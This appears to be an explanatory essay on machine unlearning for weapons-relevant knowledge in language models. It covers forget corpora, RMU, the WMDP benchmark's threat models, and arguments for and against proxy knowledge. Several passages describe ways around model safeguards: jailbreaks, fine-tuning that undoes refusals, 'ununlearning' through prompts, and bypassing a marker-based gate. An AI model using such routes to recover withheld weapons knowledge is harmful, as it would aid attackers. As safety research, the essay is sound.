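# Defining weapons-relevant knowledge as an unlearning target for language models

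## What a forget corpus is and why dangerous knowledge is hard to specify

Machine unlearning is further training of a finished AI model to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces interest in it to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Deleting a row from a database is easy, but removing it from a model that has already trained on it is harder, and researchers wanted a way to do this without discarding the whole model.

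Developers of large language models have since taken up the idea for a different purpose. These models learn virology, chemistry and computer security along with everything else in their training data, and some of that knowledge could help a person build a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. To remove it, a developer must first give the training procedure a set of documents that represent it, called the forget corpus or forget set. Choosing these documents is hard because nobody has a complete list of the facts that make a weapon possible, and such a list would itself be close to a manual.

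### Unlearning as a training problem

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes them step by step so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. Unlearning uses the same machinery with two sets of documents. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the usual form:

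$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\min_\theta$ means finding the weights that make the whole expression smallest. $D_f$ is the forget set, and $D_r$ is the retain set, whose documents represent the knowledge the model should keep. In both sets, $x$ is an input, such as a question or the opening of a passage. For a retain input, $y$ is the ordinary correct response. For a forget input, $y_f$ is what the developer wants the model to produce after unlearning, such as "I don't know". The loss $\ell(y \mid x;\theta)$ is small when a model with weights $\theta$ predicts $y$ well after $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. The number $\lambda$, which is zero or more, sets how much keeping knowledge counts relative to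 forgetting. In practice, the computer repeatedly draws a few documents from each set, computes both losses and adjusts the weights slightly.

Many methods don't need a chosen response $y_f$. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest, raises the model's prediction loss on the forget documents. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, toward random noise on forget documents and holds them steady on retain documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released RMU together with a public set of test questions on weapons-related knowledge. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still starts from RMU's two-part objective.

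*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) points out that the loss in gradient ascent has no upper bound, so a model trained this way for too long writes nonsense. The retain set can also cause problems, because it can hold only a sample of what the model should keep, and the knowledge left out of that sample is most at risk.

### The documents as the working definition

The formula has no term for weapons, so a developer's idea of what the model should lose, however clear, can affect the weights only through the documents in $D_f$ and $D_r$. As Liu and colleagues note, the forget documents need not come from the model's own training data. They are examples of a target, and the developer hopes the effect will spread to other texts with the same content.

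How far it spreads depends on how the model has stored things. Suppose a developer takes one step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$. The weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$, where $g_F$ is the gradient (the direction in which the loss on $F$ rises fastest) and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use a standard approximation to show that the loss on any other set of texts $D$ then changes by about

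$$\eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they point the same way and near zero when they are nearly perpendicular. So a step on the forget set disturbs other knowledge only as far as the two overlap inside the model, regardless of what the set's compiler intended.

The same researchers tested this on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about invented authors. They chose 20 of these authors, took a model that had learned ten facts about each, and ran gradient ascent on five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31 on those five facts, and to 0.62 on the five that the request left out. But it had also fallen to 0.66 on facts about other authors, which were outside the request. Almost all of the drop on the omitted facts therefore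 came from the general damage that the procedure did to the model.

In a second run, Kim and colleagues added to the forget set five facts per author that the model had never learned. This time the probability the model assigned to the other authors' facts dropped to 0.41. They suggest that a gradient computed on unknown material has no stored fact to act on, so it overlaps broadly with everything else. A forget set therefore leaves knowledge behind if it is incomplete and damages knowledge that should stay if it is too broad.

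This finding may not carry over fully to weapons. Invented biographies are strings of unconnected facts, while one fact in a science often implies another, so forgetting may spread further there. Gradient ascent with no retain term is also a crude method. But results also depend on the choice of documents with better methods and real subject matter. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, applied RMU to one model, Mistral-7B, with the same retain set and different cybersecurity forget sets. With the corpus that experts had assembled for WMDP, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 50% to 48%. With CTFTime, a corpus that another team had scraped and filtered by simpler rules, the score fell to under 5%, and the model forgot slightly less cybersecurity.

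### A request without a list

A person who invokes the right to erasure asks for something fairly definite. The company can look for that person's records, remove them from the training data and, if it can afford to, train a new model from scratch on the rest. Researchers call this retraining the gold standard. It gives unlearning a clear goal, which is to produce a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on those records. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) regards privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because the things to remove are specific and identifiable.

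Even for privacy requests, it can be unclear what should be deleted. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers family photographs, or photographs in which the person stands in the background. They also observe that a model could still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned the format from many other phone numbers. These problems are real, but they concern borderline cases, and the central cases are easy to identify.

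Knowledge that helps build a weapon has no such core. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes requests to forget instances that one can enumerate, such as clinical records, from requests to forget a domain that one cannot, such as biosecurity. To define the forget set for a domain, the paper assumes a function $\phi$ that assigns every text to a subject. The forget set is all the training texts that $\phi$ assigns to the unwanted subject. An ideal set would also include every paraphrase and logical consequence of those texts, even those that nobody has written down. It is easy to imagine how $\phi$ would sort most pages for the Harry Potter novels, another of the paper's examples, but we have no such function for weapons-relevant knowledge.

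Dangerous knowledge is hard to specify partly because it is not confined to particular documents. Bogen and colleagues explain that a developer can retrain a model without a given paper on designing viruses, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model can assemble from many texts, most of them harmless. A high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Removing all of school chemistry would close off that route but would also remove far too much useful knowledge, and removing less requires deciding which parts of an ordinary science to exclude.

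Whether an explanation is dangerous also depends on who is asking. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe from elsewhere and wants help with the steps they do not follow, or who lacks a single detail that is harmless on its own. Giving the same explanation to a student is just teaching. Nothing in a document shows who will read it, so a forget set cannot include it for one reader and leave it out for the other. This conflict is especially sharp in computer security, where defenders and attackers work with the same facts about vulnerabilities. Barez and colleagues expect that developers will have to revise their targets repeatedly as they discover new ways for harmful abilities to appear.

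Knowledge is dual-use when it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research. Knowledge of this research lets a model help with vaccines, but might also let it help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A forget corpus for weapons can create this risk, because a well-organised collection of the most dangerous material would be useful to the people that unlearning is meant to hinder.

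Proxy knowledge is related to hazardous knowledge but less dangerous, and developers target or test it instead. The WMDP benchmark uses proxies so that its questions can be published without helping attackers.

### Refusal training, data filtering and unlearning

Unlearning is one of several ways to keep a model from helping with weapons, and not all of them need a forget corpus. The most familiar alternative is refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline examples of harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, so users can sometimes get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the training. For the same reason, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the refusals, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

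Refusal training requires a policy for which requests the model should answer, but developers don't have to decide which parts of biology it may know. They can have the model explain a topic in one setting and decline in another, and can change the rule later without having to teach the model anything again.

Pretraining data filtering removes chosen documents or tokens (words and word fragments) before a model is first trained. This requires a decision about every document in the training data. A classifier usually does the sorting, so what gets removed depends on the examples the classifier learns from. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a hazardous-biology classifier that caught 98% of the documents it should catch, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it removed more than 8% of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that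 unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that drops whole documents also removes good material. Finer filters help, but *DETER* (November 2026), which combines filtering with active suppression during pretraining, describes even refined filters as estimates of which data teach the target knowledge.

Unlearning is applied after training and requires the same judgement about what counts as hazardous as filtering the training data does, but it fails differently when that judgement is wrong. A filter has to find every relevant document, and it typically errs by missing some or discarding too many. A forget corpus can be a small sample, so unlearning depends on how well that sample represents the rest of the hazardous material. Unlearning also does less than its name suggests. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which keeps data from ever influencing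 the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, and they class most unlearning of language models as suppression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that current unlearning algorithms can be fragile and can affect other abilities. In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum still classed unlearning as exploratory and reported that developers relied more on safeguards they apply after release.

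### From a corpus to lower risk

A developer who makes a model unlearn a proxy for dangerous knowledge wants fewer people to succeed in causing harm. The developer can directly observe only that the model's loss rose on some documents and its score fell on some test questions. Inferring a reduction in harm from these changes requires three assumptions, any of which could fail while the others hold.

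The forget corpus has to represent the proxy knowledge. If experts decide to remove a certain branch of virology, the documents they gather must cover that branch as the model has learned it, and little else. The TOFU experiment gives reason to doubt that unlearning will also remove knowledge from that branch that the documents leave out.

A proxy works only if removing it also removes the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that it does, at least in large part, when the hazardous knowledge builds on the proxy. But a model may still infer the missing knowledge from what it retains, so some researchers set a stricter standard, which *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls deep unlearning: a fact counts as removed only if the model cannot infer it this way. A forget corpus made of proxies deliberately omits the hazardous facts, so a developer cannot use the corpus itself to check whether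 a model meets this standard.

Last, a model's lack of hazardous knowledge has to reduce real misuse. Li and colleagues reason that a model that scores low on their questions probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. They grant that a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. But a user can find a document elsewhere and paste it into the prompt, and the model can then reason about material that its developer had removed. How much the removal matters depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the other resources available, and no test of the model alone can measure that.

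## The argument for targeting proxy knowledge, and the objections to it

The case that Li and colleagues make for targeting proxies instead of the hazardous knowledge itself rests on three premises:

1. A direct collection of hazardous information would help attackers.
2. Hazardous knowledge has precursors, neighbours and components, which are less dangerous and which experts can therefore collect.
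3. A model that loses these also loses much of the hazardous knowledge that depends on them.

If the premises hold, a developer can weaken a model's hazardous knowledge without compiling that knowledge. The first premise is a stronger argument against publishing such a collection than against holding one privately, and Li and colleagues did keep 122 sensitive biology questions private to check the third premise. Most objections are aimed at the third premise, which is a claim about how pieces of knowledge depend on one another inside a model. It could be true, for example, of components of the hazardous knowledge but false of neighbouring knowledge.

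### Green, yellow and red knowledge

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three hazard levels. Green knowledge is basic knowledge that the model should keep, such as general biology and general facts about computer security, like what ransomware is. Yellow knowledge is specialised but is not a weapon in itself. It includes expert-level virology, reverse genetics (the methods for reconstructing viruses) and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Red knowledge is what an attacker ultimately wants, such as how to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

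All the WMDP questions come from the yellow level. Unlearning yellow knowledge achieves the developer's aim only if the model also loses red knowledge and keeps green knowledge.

### Precursors and other routes to the same knowledge

A precursor is something a person has to know before they can acquire hazardous knowledge. For example, Li and colleagues treat published research on making dangerous pathogens more transmissible or virulent as a precursor to developing novel viruses. They expect that a model made to unlearn this research will also lose "a large subset" of the knowledge about developing novel viruses.

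That follows only if the model has no other way to reach the hazardous knowledge. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, state the condition formally. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts that unlearning removes, and $R$ a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. Write $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

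$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning, which means removing a fact and blocking every deduction of it. They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules connecting those relationships. For example, if a model knows who a woman's husband is and that he is a child's father, the rules let anyone deduce that the child is hers. Removing either fact blocks that deduction, but another may be possible through the child's sister. They tried four unlearning methods on four models, targeting a single fact each time. The methods could remove the fact itself without much damage, but when they had to block every deduction of it, they either failed or erased more than 20% of the irrelevant facts.

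*Making LLMs Truly Forget* repeats the exercise with facts about Harry Potter characters that two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, had learned. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes, and found about 30 routes to each. They scored forgetting from 0, where the routes are as strong as before, to 1, where all are broken. They also checked whether the model still gave the same answers about neighbouring facts.

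With gradient ascent on Gemma, unlearning only the target facts gave a forgetting score of 0.55. Also unlearning every supporting fact the search had found raised the score to 1.0, but the model then gave none of its earlier answers about neighbouring facts, and its score on a general reasoning test fell from 0.81 to zero. On Qwen, the same treatment scored 0.96 for forgetting with little loss of reasoning. The researchers' own method unlearns a minimum cut, the smallest set of facts that breaks every known route to the targets. On Gemma, it scored 0.69 for forgetting and preserved 90% of the neighbouring answers. The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, its average forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a field such as virology contains far more than 200 facts.

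These results give the precursor argument some support, since removing supporting facts made the targets harder to reach. But finding the minimum cut requires a map of the routes to each target. For a weapon, that map would be the kind of collection the first premise warns against. Without the map, a developer has to guess which precursors matter.

The experiments also differ from proxy unlearning in that they removed the target fact along with its supporting facts, while unlearning a proxy corpus removes only the supporting facts. A student who never learned the precursor could not follow the advanced material, but a model may have memorised a passage of that material from its training data and can then reproduce it even after the precursor is removed.

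### Neighbours and how far forgetting spreads

Neighbouring knowledge is close in topic to the hazardous knowledge but does not necessarily lead to it. Li and colleagues give the example of chemistry, where questions about obtaining or synthesising chemicals range from harmless to very sensitive. They collected questions near the boundary to stand in for the ones beyond it. This works only if making a model forget the answers to the collected questions also makes it forget the answers to the more sensitive ones.

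The TOFU experiment gave little sign of such spreading, but Li and colleagues' results on real subjects are more informative. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three models, then tested the models on nearby subjects. The figures below are the percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly before and after the removal. Guessing would give 25%. The chemistry questions come from WMDP and the rest from MMLU, the general knowledge test.

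| Model | Virology | College biology | Computer security | College computer science | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 52 → 26 | 68 → 63 | 65 → 45 | 50 → 49 | 46 → 46 |
| Yi-34B | 57 → 22 | 89 → 84 | 84 → 46 | 63 → 57 | 59 → 55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50 → 34 | 83 → 81 | 80 → 58 | 64 → 67 | 55 → 55 |

Forgetting clearly spread within a topic. Two of the three models scored at or near chance in virology, while scores fell only a few points in college biology and barely changed in chemistry. This is encouraging for the neighbour argument, since forgetting that reached these questions could plausibly reach red knowledge too. But Li and colleagues describe the lost material as introductory virology and computer security, which puts it at the green level, where they wanted to avoid forgetting.

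*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of damage to the vocabulary, sentence patterns and lines of reasoning that hazardous and harmless science share. On that account, forgetting depends on how closely a text resembles the forget set, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the text is. The retain set made the damage worse because Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text, which gave RMU no examples of harmless virology to protect. They had collected such examples, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set.

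It is also unclear how much of the drop is forgetting. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect of methods like RMU comes from noise the altered model adds to its activations on hazardous text, while the knowledge remains. A low virology score might then show only that virology vocabulary triggers the noise. Li and colleagues partly answer this objection by training simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the models' internal activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing.

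Li and colleagues did no unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. So they never tested the neighbour relation in the field they used to illustrate it.

### Components and their other uses

A component is a part of the hazardous knowledge. In Li and colleagues' example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger mechanism and a way of infecting its target. Since an attacker needs all three, removing one is enough if the attacker cannot get it elsewhere, and the developer can choose the one that other users will miss least. This makes components more promising targets than precursors, where a single overlooked route to the hazardous knowledge can make the unlearning ineffective.

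Removing the parts of a concept is difficult because they tend to have other uses. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with animals in *UnUnlearning*. In their example, a model builds concepts, which they call theorems, from basic features, which they call axioms. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped. A zebra is big and striped, and gallops. A developer who wants the model to know nothing about tigers can remove the concept perfectly, but every feature of a tiger remains in the model because the concepts of cat and zebra depend on them. Removing "striped" would do more to reduce the model's knowledge of tigers, but it would also damage its knowledge of zebras.

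Li and colleagues anticipated this and wrote their questions about components that are mainly offensive, which in the example are features that no zebra has. They also left out defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols. The argument is strongest where mainly offensive components exist. Such components may be scarce in computer security, since defenders study attacks to stop them. The table is consistent with this worry, as Yi-34B lost 38 points on general computer security questions after unlearning a corpus about offensive techniques.

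### Rebuilding what is missing

A model can still reason after even a well-chosen removal, and Barez and colleagues think this limits unlearning for safety more than anything else. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that has lost a chemical synthesis or a security exploit might reconstruct it from basic chemistry or ordinary programming. They add that the model might instead arrive at a different synthesis, which could be harder to detect, but they report no experiment that shows this.

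The risk that a model will re-derive missing knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Family relationships follow from one another by strict rules, so a model that has the premises can deduce the conclusion. Much of laboratory science consists of experimental results, which a model can't always deduce from general principles. People developed the existing weapons without instructions to copy, so the knowledge is recoverable in principle, but they had laboratories and could learn from failure. Re-derivation therefore seems a greater threat in computer security, where a model can write code and test it immediately, than in biology.

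It is also a greater threat than it was in 2024, because models have become much better at combining what they know. That weakens Li and colleagues' reassurance that a high-scoring model may still be harmless. But Wu and colleagues found that unlearning methods worked better on the larger of their models, and suggest that a model that has learned more of the connections between facts may forget connected facts together. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the leading systems.

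A user can also supply the missing knowledge directly. Shumailov and colleagues coined the word "ununlearning" for this. Write $M$ for the original model, $\hat{M}$ for the same model after unlearning, and $\hat{X}$ for the inputs that the developer wanted it to forget. With a suitable prompt in front of those inputs, the unlearned model behaves much like the original:

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

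A prompt might define a forbidden concept under another name, using things the model still knows. Better unlearning methods wouldn't prevent this, because even a model trained from scratch without the forbidden documents could learn the concept from its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need to filter a model's inputs and outputs whether or not they use unlearning. They expect those filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context.

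A user who can supply the missing text already has the information, but removal would still hinder someone who doesn't know what to look for or can't tell a reliable source from a bad one. That protection shrinks when the model can search the web and find the text itself. Researchers can use open-book tests to measure how much a model gains from being given the missing text, but the WMDP questions were not designed for this. Bogen and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions leave no room for open-ended reasoning in which a user brings in new material.

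### Harm from harmless parts

The re-derivation objection applies to cases where the developer has found and removed something hazardous, but some systems may contain nothing hazardous to find. Bogen and colleagues consider a system that suggests molecules for new drugs, which is meant to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires. Only laboratory experiments and human trials can show whether a given molecule is safe for people, so the harmful knowledge is not in the system to be removed.

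One objection is that the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" resembles an older mistake about computers, which the computer scientist Ed Felten named the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. Nobody has found a reliable way to build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones, because the flexibility that makes a computer useful also makes it open to misuse.

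A defender of proxies can reply that if harm comes from combining ten facts, removing any one of them prevents it, just as with the parts of a cyberweapon. But if all ten facts are benign, the developer has to either remove something that many people use or leave the combination possible. Li and colleagues present unlearning as one safeguard among several and don't claim that it would cover every case.

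Others accept that unlearning may work but doubt that it matters, because they think an attacker's real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. Li and colleagues give three replies. First, laboratory automation, outsourcing and the spread of amateur biology may make those obstacles smaller in future. Second, some knowledge, such as where the screening of DNA orders is weak, helps a person get around them. Third, an attacker who overcomes them can cause more damage if they know about more dangerous agents. The first reply is a forecast, and the other two still need evidence that a model would be an important source of such knowledge. Trials with people are needed to settle a related dispute over whether the real barrier is hands-on laboratory skill.

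### The cost to legitimate users

Every drop in the virology score also makes the model less useful to people with good reasons to ask about virology. Li and colleagues knowingly accepted some of this loss. They included research on viral vectors, viruses modified to carry genetic material into cells, in the unlearning target even though gene therapy depends on it. They reasoned that wide public access to this information would probably bring little benefit and could do harm. A gene therapy researcher might well disagree, and the judgement depends heavily on who uses the model.

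Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning may remove knowledge that a model needs to behave safely. For example, a model that no longer understands a class of security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise one in code it is checking or writing.

One response is to target knowledge more narrowly. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing which biology requests a model refuses, contrasts developers who block broad categories of biology with those who allow nearly everything, and argues for restrictions on specific high-risk material. This approach suits refusal training, where a developer can set a precise boundary and change it later. It suits proxy unlearning less well, because proxy unlearning relies on forgetting that spreads from the documents in the corpus to the more dangerous material that experts left out. A method precise enough to spare all the harmless virology might spare that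 dangerous material too. A developer can reduce this conflict with better retain documents, but the retain set then has to define the boundary between harmless and dangerous knowledge, which the forget set could not do.

### An unrestricted model for approved users

Li and colleagues' main answer to the objection that unlearning removes knowledge some users legitimately need is to serve two models. Ordinary users would get the unlearned one, while virologists, security professionals and people who test models for dangerous abilities could apply for the original. This builds on an existing proposal for structured access, in which a developer keeps the model on its own computers and decides what each user may do with it. The developer would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. OpenAI had already set a small precedent by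 giving outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions.

This arrangement lets a developer give some users knowledge that it withholds from others, which can't be done just by choosing which documents to forget. It also makes a broad forget corpus easier to justify, because the people who most need the missing knowledge have another way to get it. But somebody then has to make the hard decision about people instead of documents, such as whether a student, an independent researcher or a laboratory in another country qualifies, and an impostor who passes the check gets all the withheld knowledge.

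Developers could produce the two models in several ways. The simplest is to keep the model from before unlearning. A developer that filters its training data could further train a copy of the filtered model on the withheld documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers let examples from the target field update only a reserved portion of the weights, then set that portion to zero after training to remove what it holds. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) argues that such methods have an advantage over filtering because they can produce both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

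*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) goes further and keeps a single model with all its knowledge. Training teaches the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker stands at the start of its reply, and to refuse otherwise. The developer's software writes the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt gets a refusal. This avoids any loss of scientific knowledge, but it gives up the main attraction of unlearning, which is that a model can't reveal what it doesn't know. The paper acknowledges the risk if someone finds a way around the marker.

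Researchers disagree about whether removing dual-use biology is worthwhile at all for a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer. The sceptics argue that removing a narrow set of documents leaves enough surrounding science for a capable model to help with weapons, and that removing a broad set would make it a poor tool for biologists. If the model can also search the web, the developer needs a classifier to monitor the model's inputs and outputs anyway. A good enough classifier makes removal largely redundant and is quicker to update when a new threat appears.

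Supporters of removal reply that only a small group of scientists needs the most dangerous knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the much larger public. A general model with university-level biology would serve nearly everyone, and registered specialists could use a version that retains the dangerous knowledge. Supporters also think that careful removal can limit the damage to useful knowledge, for example by replacing the removed documents with harmless biology. Removal would still offer some protection if a user got past the classifier or a thief copied the public model's weights.

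The sceptics' argument seems stronger where a developer has good classifiers and controls every use of the model, though it does not cover stolen weights. It also does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. For those models, keeping the knowledge out of the weights may be the only safeguard left. Li and colleagues' unlearning method would not provide that safeguard for long, because an unlearned model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered when they trained it further on the cybersecurity forget corpus.

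## How experts built the WMDP questions and corpora

A developer who accepts the argument for proxies must still decide which precursors, neighbours and components to collect. For WMDP, Li and colleagues left that choice to specialists, who started from accounts of how an attacker would proceed. The specialists' choices determine what a low score on the benchmark means. In biology and cybersecurity, those choices also shaped the documents that researchers use for unlearning.

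The specialists came from a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and companies. According to Li and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, assembled it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In October 2023 the White House had issued an executive order calling for research into whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. WMDP has questions on chemical, biological and cyber weapons, but none on radiological or nuclear weapons.

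### From threat models to questions

For each field, the experts first wrote a threat model describing the steps an attacker must complete and where a language model might help. They then chose subdomains within those steps, and specialists wrote questions an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Experts also removed questions they considered too sensitive to publish, and lawyers advised on export controls. The work cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 per question.

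AI companies already had private, hand-run tests of whether a model could help with a few specific attacks. Li and colleagues objected that outside researchers could not study these tests, and that a model that failed on a few routes to a weapon might still help with others. They wanted a public test that covered many routes and that a computer could score, so every WMDP question is multiple-choice with four options.

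Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has memorised a sentence can do as well on a multiple-choice question as a model that understands the subject. They expected memorised facts to be especially common in the biology set, because the writers took many questions from open-access papers that the models had probably seen in training. This is a problem for the proxy argument, because a model that has only memorised an answer may not use it to work out anything else, and unlearning that answer may leave more dangerous knowledge intact. Li and colleagues suggest that future test writers use papers published after a model's training data ends, or ask questions whose answers are hard to find by searching.

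### The biology questions

According to Li and colleagues, AI could add to biological threats by giving more people access to known agents or by speeding up research that leads to new ones. They concentrated on agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic. They expected most of the new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make such agents easier to obtain or modify. The set also includes some questions on highly lethal but non-contagious agents, such as anthrax.

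The threat model begins with ideation, when someone plans a biological attack. The attacker then repeats four stages until they release the agent. In the design stage, the attacker obtains a blueprint for the agent, such as its genetic sequence. The build stage requires protocols, reagents and equipment to make the agent. In the test stage, the attacker measures the agent's properties, and in the learn stage, they use the results to revise the design.

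The experts chose six categories of dual-use biology to cover this chain:

- Bioweapons and bioterrorism, which uses public material on past weapons programmes and attacks.
- Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (233 questions), on published research into making existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent.
- Viral vector research (228 questions), on the modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells.
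- Reverse genetics and easy editing, which includes protocols for reconstructing viruses.
- Expanding access (135 questions), on knowledge that makes it easier to acquire or release a pathogen, including ways around export controls and the screening of DNA orders.
- Dual-use virology (228 questions).

The first and fourth categories account for the other 449 of the 1,273 questions. Li and colleagues assign bioweapons history, enhanced pathogens and viral vectors to the ideation stage, and reverse genetics and expanding access to the build stage. For the test and learn stages, they included questions about laboratory tests that measure a virus's characteristics.

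The experts set out to cover every part of the chain but named no category for the design stage. A low score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could help someone at that stage.

The set deliberately covers release only in part. The history category includes many aspects of release, but the experts added nothing further about releasing potential pandemic pathogens because they considered the information too sensitive. They also note that a public benchmark can't even list every area of dual-use biology. The set leaves out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because unlearning it would make a model less useful to people doing legitimate work. An outsider therefore can't always tell whether a topic is absent from WMDP because it is too dangerous to publish or because it is too valuable to remove from a model.

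Several inclusions were judgement calls. Viral vector research, which gene therapy depends on, makes up 18% of the biology questions. The experts described it as an emerging area of risk, so they were relying on a forecast of misuse rather than past cases.

The history of bioweapons was an easier choice. Li and colleagues argue that removing a model's knowledge of past weapons programmes has little effect on general biology or work on countermeasures. The loss would be noticeable to historians and arms control specialists, who are a small group.

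Li and colleagues describe the build-stage categories as mostly knowledge that a person with little skill can easily find in routine online sources. This is a good reason to think that publishing the questions does little harm, but it also weakens the case for removing the knowledge from a model, because an attacker can look it up instead.

The experts also tried to include some tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and usually comes from doing the work. Their example is knowing how to troubleshoot a failed experiment. A question with four answer choices can test only the part of this skill that someone has put into words.

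### The cybersecurity questions

For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues followed published models of how attackers break into computer systems. They divided an attack into four stages:

- In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target (20 questions).
- In weaponisation and vulnerability discovery, the attacker looks for a flaw in the target's systems and writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it (1,242 questions).
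- In exploitation, the attacker uses the exploit to deliver harmful software to the target (272 questions).
- In post-exploitation, the attacker keeps control of the machine without alerting anyone (182 questions).

Another 271 questions test background knowledge, for a total of 1,987. The experts put most of their effort into the second stage because it is often the hardest part of an attack. They also thought language models were especially likely to help there, because these models can process large amounts of unstructured data. If so, people with much less skill could carry out attacks that previously required experts.

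This emphasis has a large effect on the reported score, which is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. If category $c$ has $n_c$ of the $N$ questions and the model's accuracy in that category is $a_c$, the overall score is

$$A = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, a_c$$

The number of questions in each category acts as its weight in the score. Weaponisation and vulnerability discovery make up 63% of the cybersecurity score and reconnaissance makes up 1%, so a model could lose everything it knows about reconnaissance with almost no change in its result. The experts explained why they favoured one stage of cybersecurity. The biology question counts also act as weights, although the experts did not present them as estimates of how dangerous each category is.

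Many of the cybersecurity questions test a skill more than knowledge of facts. There are 283 on reading assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, 300 on reviewing functions in a program, and 298 on interpreting packets, the units of data that computers send over a network. Together they make up 44% of the cybersecurity questions. A model that reads code well might answer many of them without having studied any hacking material, and security engineers use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and capabilities. This distinction suggests that a forget corpus of hacking texts will have less effect on these questions than a corpus of virology papers has on virology questions.

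The cybersecurity questions were also harder for the models of 2024. GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly but only 55% of the cybersecurity ones. Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model, scored 64% and 44%. Random guessing gives 25%, so Zephyr's score could fall only 19 points in cybersecurity before reaching chance, compared with 39 in biology. A small drop in a cybersecurity score can therefore mean that a model has lost much of its above-chance performance.

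Li and colleagues concede that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They give the example of detecting unusual activity on a network, where better methods would help power grid operators notice an intruder but could also help the intruder imitate normal use. Partly for this reason, they think the biology set is probably the better guide for unlearning, though they consider the cybersecurity set a useful measure of what a model knows.

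### The chemistry questions, and why there is no chemistry corpus

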